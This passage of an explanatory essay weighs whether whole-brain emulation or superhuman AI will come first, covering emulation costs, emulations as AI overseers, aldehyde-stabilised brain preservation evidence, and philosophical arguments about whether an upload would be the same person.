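In Hanson's imagined economy, emulations are the cheapest workers able to do human jobs, and their wages pay for the computers they run on. Once superhuman AI exists, an emulation costing around $40,000 an hour to run would compete with programs that write a memo for a few cents.

Better engineering would make emulations cheaper, but it would make AI cheaper too. The brain evolved to learn using the chemistry available to its cells, and much of it does things that have little to do with abstract thought. A faithful emulation would have to reproduce all of this. Even a smaller network trained to imitate the emulation would probably be less competitive than one trained without that constraint. That would leave emulations with work where the customer insists on a human, or on a particular person. For example, a family might pay to talk to a grandmother who had died.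 Such demand could support some emulations, but not enough to make up an economy.

An upload with enough money would not have to work. At $40,000 an hour, a year of continuous life would cost $350 million, and a fund earning 5 percent a year would need $7 billion to pay for it indefinitely. If the price fell tenfold each decade, roughly as fast as memory speed has improved, a year would cost $350,000 after thirty years. Superhuman AI might bring the price down much sooner.

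Storing an upload costs far less than running it. The 2.7 petabytes needed to describe one brain's synapses would fit on about $30,000 worth of hard disks, while running the upload for one waking day would cost about $1 million at current prices. An early upload might therefore spend most of its time switched off, and would then depend on somebody else to switch it on again.

### Who would decide

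If superhuman AI comes first, whoever or whatever holds power afterwards will decide whether anyone gets uploaded. Chalmers doubts that our successors will want to reconstruct everyone who ever lived. He considers leaving them a bank account with compound interest as payment, but isn't sure today's financial system would still matter to them.

*Planning for preservation in the age of AI*, an essay paid for by the brain-preservation company Nectome, argues that if AI goes well, it might revive preserved people closer to 2050 than to 2350. If AI kills everyone, people in storage die too, although the essay allows that an indifferent AI might keep them as historical records or to trade with aliens. Nobody can put a sensible probability on that, and being revived for an AI's purposes might be worse than staying dead. If AI stalls, the essay treats preservation like other medical spending on a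 small chance of a longer life.

Uploads would also depend on whoever owned the computer, who could pause, copy or edit them without asking. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving bodies and brains for later revival, raises the danger of living on an operating system whose controller does not have the upload's interests at heart. It adds that this should worry people more if they believe the emulation would really be them. Catherine Liang, a doctoral student at MIT quoted by the McGovern Institute, warns that access, consent, ownership and the legal rights of digital minds would become serious problems.

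The first emulations will probably be generic rather than copies of particular people. When individual uploads become possible, the first volunteers will have to die in a procedure that nobody has tested on a person, and the resulting emulation could be confused or permanently altered. Someone who could safely wait would do better to let others go first. For one person's survival, reliable emulation therefore matters more than early emulation, and superhuman AI might help make it reliable.

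### Emulations as overseers or as a record of human values

Some supporters think emulated copies of a few trusted people could supervise powerful AI systems or, as Byrnes would like, work out how to make them safe. If 1 percent of the world's AI chips ran 20 emulations at five times natural speed, they would do about as much thinking as 100 people. At $2 an hour for each chip, that would cost $7 billion a year. A hundred living professionals, each working 2,000 hours a year at $200 an hour, would cost $40 million a year, and they could use AI tools.

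The extra cost might be justified if emulations were much more trustworthy than AI. People have long experience of judging human motives, and an emulation would at least start with human ones. But small errors in its learning rules could change its character, and even a perfect emulation of an honest person might not stay honest after being copied, sped up, cut off from ordinary life and given unusual power. Researchers have also put far more effort into examining and training language models than into checking emulated brains.

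A more ambitious proposal is to improve an emulation step by step until it is superhuman, so that the first superintelligence begins as a person. Chalmers thinks a person could survive gradual enhancement if each stage kept enough psychological continuity with the one before. That continuity might be hard to preserve, because ordinary drugs already change people's memory and emotions, and making someone vastly cleverer is a much larger intervention. Everyone would also have to refrain from developing superhuman AI in the meantime, although AI would be easier to improve than an emulation.

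Emulations might instead serve as a record of human values that AI developers could consult. This would take only a few emulations, so cost matters less. But developers can also learn about human values from living people, who can answer surveys and take part in experiments without dying, and from language models trained on human writing, which already contain a detailed picture of human moral opinion. One emulated person would also be a poor sample of humanity.

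Researchers could restart an emulation from exactly the same state, which they can't do with a living person, and present an argument in several ways to see whether its conclusions changed. If the emulation is conscious, each restart would raise the question of what researchers owed to the version they had stopped. Long reflection would also be slow, since a century of thought at five times natural speed takes 20 years. Emulations might still be useful for decisions that a society could postpone that long, but they would be too late for decisions made just after superhuman AI arrived.

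### Preserving a brain and waiting

Someone who expects to die before uploading becomes possible could try to have their brain preserved. The best-tested method, aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, has three stages:

1. Pumps wash the blood out of the brain and replace it with a solution of aldehydes, such as formaldehyde or glutaraldehyde. These chemicals bond proteins together, which holds the tissue in place and stops it decaying.
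2. The pumps gradually add a cryoprotectant, a kind of antifreeze. Adding it quickly would draw water out of the cells and crush them, and the aldehydes provide the time to go slowly.
3. Technicians cool the brain for storage, and the cryoprotectant prevents ice from forming.

The treatment kills the cells, so a preserved person could return only as an upload or through future technology that could reverse its chemical effects. According to Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, the method keeps the brain's wiring and the shapes of glia, and should also keep proteins, fats and genetic material roughly where they were. The treatment stops all activity and erases the differences in electrical charge and chemical concentration that living cells maintain.

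In 2010 the neuroscientist Ken Hayworth started the Brain Preservation Foundation, which offered a $100,000 prize for preserving a large mammal's brain. The wiring had to survive across the whole brain, according to the foundation's *Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreserved Pig Brain Evaluation Images*. *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation*, an account by Nectome's founder, Aurelia Song, describes how Hayworth watched her preserve a rabbit and a pig over three days and sealed the samples with tamper-proof stickers whenever he left them. He imaged randomly chosen pieces at 8 and 16 nanometres. He and Sebastian Seung, a Princeton neuroscientist, then traced neurons through the images and awarded her the prize.

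This is good evidence about samples from animals under ideal conditions. Human patients are harder because the law forbids starting the pumps before a doctor has declared death. Song spent nine years adapting the method and concluded from experiments on rats that preservation must begin within about twelve minutes of the heart stopping. In a pig, her team finished the surgery in four and a half minutes, and the brain looked traceable afterwards. Outside reviewers also found a rat brain traceable after a five-minute delay, even though half of it had been kept at 60°C overnight. The reviewer who arranged that test then recommended a $550,000 investment in the company.

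Song preserved a human brain 90 minutes after death. It was the best-preserved whole human brain she had seen, but Hayworth did not think its neurons could be traced. In practice, meeting the twelve-minute limit requires a planned, medically assisted death, which many countries forbid and others allow only for the terminally ill.

Other recent results from human brains are no better:

- *Organ donation and brain preservation after assisted dying* describes a patient whose autopsy took place 20 hours after death. Synapses were still visible, but holes had formed throughout the surrounding tissue.
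- Slaughter, Garrood and colleagues (2026), in *Perfusion quality does not necessarily predict ultrastructural preservation after hyperosmotic brain perfusion*, treated the brains of three people and a dog with a preserving solution that also draws out water. The brains looked well preserved to the eye and on scans, but electron microscopes showed shrunken branches and distorted membranes.
- Methods that skip the aldehydes tend to shrink the brain. *Honey, I shrunk the brain* examines one group's report that it can reverse the damage. The group had not published the data for this, and its human evidence came from one man whose brain had been short of oxygen for two days before he died.

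Slaughter and colleagues' result suggests that a preservation company should inspect samples with an electron microscope before telling a family that a procedure worked. Fixed brains stored in fluid can keep their shape for decades, but some molecules gradually stop reacting with antibodies, and an emulation might need antibody labels to identify receptors. *Cryopreservation of aldehyde-fixed whole brains* (Garrood, Keberle and colleagues, 2026) gives a protocol for storing fixed brains below freezing.

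Even a perfectly preserved brain is useful only if its structure holds the person's memories. Surgeons sometimes cool patients until the brain's electrical activity stops, and *Structural brain preservation* reports that long-term memory and personality survive this with little harm. Long-term memories therefore do not depend on continuous firing, though the last thoughts before death probably do. But these patients' cells start working again, unlike fixed cells. In one study, the dendritic spines on some neurons disappeared in the cold and returned to the same places on warming. A scan taken while the spines were missing might omit something the living brain would have restored.

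In one experiment, worms also remembered what they had learned before being frozen and revived. But *Extending biostasis to pregnancy*, whose authors include a researcher from that experiment, notes that nobody has independently repeated it. The experiment tested freezing rather than preservation with aldehydes.

In Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues' survey, 70.5 percent of neuroscientists thought that long-term memory is stored mainly in the connections between neurons and the strengths of those connections. But only 45.6 percent agreed that a complete static map of a brain, down to individual molecules, would in principle reveal a specific memory, and 32.1 percent disagreed. Their median estimate of the chance that some memories could be decoded from an ideally preserved brain was 41 percent, though the answers clustered around 10 and 75 percent. Decoding one known memory from a preserved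 animal would do much to settle the disagreement.

For a well-preserved person, the delay before emulation matters mainly because storage can fail. If the yearly risk of losing a brain were 1 percent, the brain would have a 95 percent chance of lasting five years and a 61 percent chance of lasting fifty. Brains preserved by Nectome should tolerate power cuts better than ordinary frozen ones, because they can be stored at temperatures found in Arctic permafrost. The company will also agree to cremate clients if events they specified in advance make revival look dangerous.

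Preservation might affect whether emulation or superhuman AI arrives first. The essay that Nectome commissioned argues that people who see superintelligence as their only escape from death have a reason to rush it, and that a credible alternative would weaken that reason. The effect is probably small, because few people have signed up for preservation so far and developers have other motives for hurrying.

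### Would the upload be the same person?

Chalmers asks whether an upload would be conscious and, separately, whether it would be the person who was scanned. To answer the first question, he imagines gradual uploading, in which tiny devices replace neurons one at a time and respond exactly as the neurons did, so the person's behaviour never changes. If consciousness disappeared, either it would vanish suddenly when one neuron was replaced, or it would fade while the person sincerely insisted that everything seemed normal. Chalmers finds both implausible and concludes that the person would stay conscious throughout. If so, a fully replaced brain would be conscious, and so would any computer with the same organisation.

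The argument assumes perfect replacements, which an early emulation would not be. People who think consciousness requires living tissue can also reject the argument by accepting that consciousness fades during the replacement. Another objection is that minds depend on bodies and surroundings as well as brains. Caitlin Lienkaemper, a neuroscientist at MIT, told the McGovern Institute, "I am my body as much as I am my thoughts." *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) answers that an emulation would then have to include the body and the environment.

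A conscious upload might still be somebody else. An identical twin with exactly the same brain organisation would not be you, and would not keep you alive if you died. Chalmers sets out an argument on each side:

- **Against survival.** Suppose a scan leaves Dave's brain unharmed and creates a digital Dave. The living Dave keeps his house and his friends, and the digital one looks like a copy. If the copy is not Dave while the original lives, it is hard to see how destroying the original could turn the copy into Dave.
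- **For survival.** Suppose surgeons replace 1 percent of Dave's brain each month for 100 months. No single step seems to kill him, so the fully digital result is Dave. Now shorten the process to hours, then minutes, then seconds. If Dave survives all of these, it is hard to see why he would not survive replacement in an instant, which is close to destructive uploading.

Chalmers leans towards thinking that people survive destructive uploading, the only kind that present scanning methods allow, but he would hesitate to try it. He is fairly confident that people would survive gradual uploading, which would require technology that nobody has begun to develop.

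Wiley and Koene (2015), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, argue that preferring the gradual method makes no sense, because it would be arbitrary to pick a speed of replacement, or a distance between the old brain and the new one, at which the process begins to kill people. Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, replies that speed matters for ordinary things. If a garage replaces a car's parts over many years, it is still the same car, but if the garage replaces them all overnight, the owner has a new one. Weber's explanation is that the old parts help to bring about the later state of the whole during gradual replacement, but hardly contribute to it during sudden replacement. On this account, a person could reasonably expect to survive gradual uploading but not a scan.

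Preserving Hope compares uploading an animal with uploading a photo, where the file on the computer simply is the photo. Whether an uploaded person would likewise be the original is disputed, because people do not ordinarily think that a person can exist in two places at once. Practical Ethics, an Oxford University blog, prefers the comparison with an embryo that splits into identical twins. The twins are two individuals, so neither can be the embryo they came from.

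Asking uploads whether they had survived would not help much. Chalmers expects most people to accept gradual uploading once their friends have come through it and report feeling the same. But a respondent in the biostasis survey pointed out that a faithful emulation of an enthusiast would be enthusiastic about having survived, while one of a sceptic would be distressed. Either reaction would show that the copy was accurate, but not whether the original person had survived.

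Philosophers are divided too. In a 2009 survey of 931 of them, 38 percent thought a person would survive a teleporter that destroyed the body and rebuilt it from new matter, and 31 percent thought the person would die. Those who believed identity depends on psychological continuity chose survival by 67 to 22 percent, while those with a biological view chose death by 70 to 12 percent.

The main answers have different consequences for someone who has to wait for emulation until after superhuman AI:

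| View of identity | Would someone survive destructive uploading? | What a late arrival would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Biological: the living brain or body must continue | No | The date of emulation makes no difference, but medicine that keeps the body alive does |
| Psychological: memories and character must continue in the right way | Yes, if the upload is conscious | A well-preserved person can wait |
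| Closest continuer: the person is whichever successor is most closely related | Yes, if the original has gone | A preserved person can wait, but reviving the original brain as well could change the answer |
| Derek Parfit's view: survival matters more than strict identity, and one person can survive as several | Yes, in the sense that matters | A preserved person can wait, and extra copies do no harm |
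| Gradual only, as Weber argues | No | The person must stay alive until neuron replacement exists, or be revived first |

The order of arrival therefore matters least to people who accept destructive uploading and can be preserved well, and to those who think no upload could be them. It matters more to people who accept only gradual uploading, because they have to live until the technology exists. For them, superhuman AI coming first could be good news if it is safe, since human researchers have no plausible schedule for replacing neurons one by one.

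Chalmers also considers whether a superintelligent AI might reconstruct people who leave no preserved brain, using videos, writings, medical scans and other people's memories. Anyone who accepts delayed uploading might count that as survival. These records would hold only a tiny fraction of the information that synapses could, so the AI would have to guess most of the rest. Chalmers himself plans to keep writing about uploading in the hope that his successors will reconstruct him.
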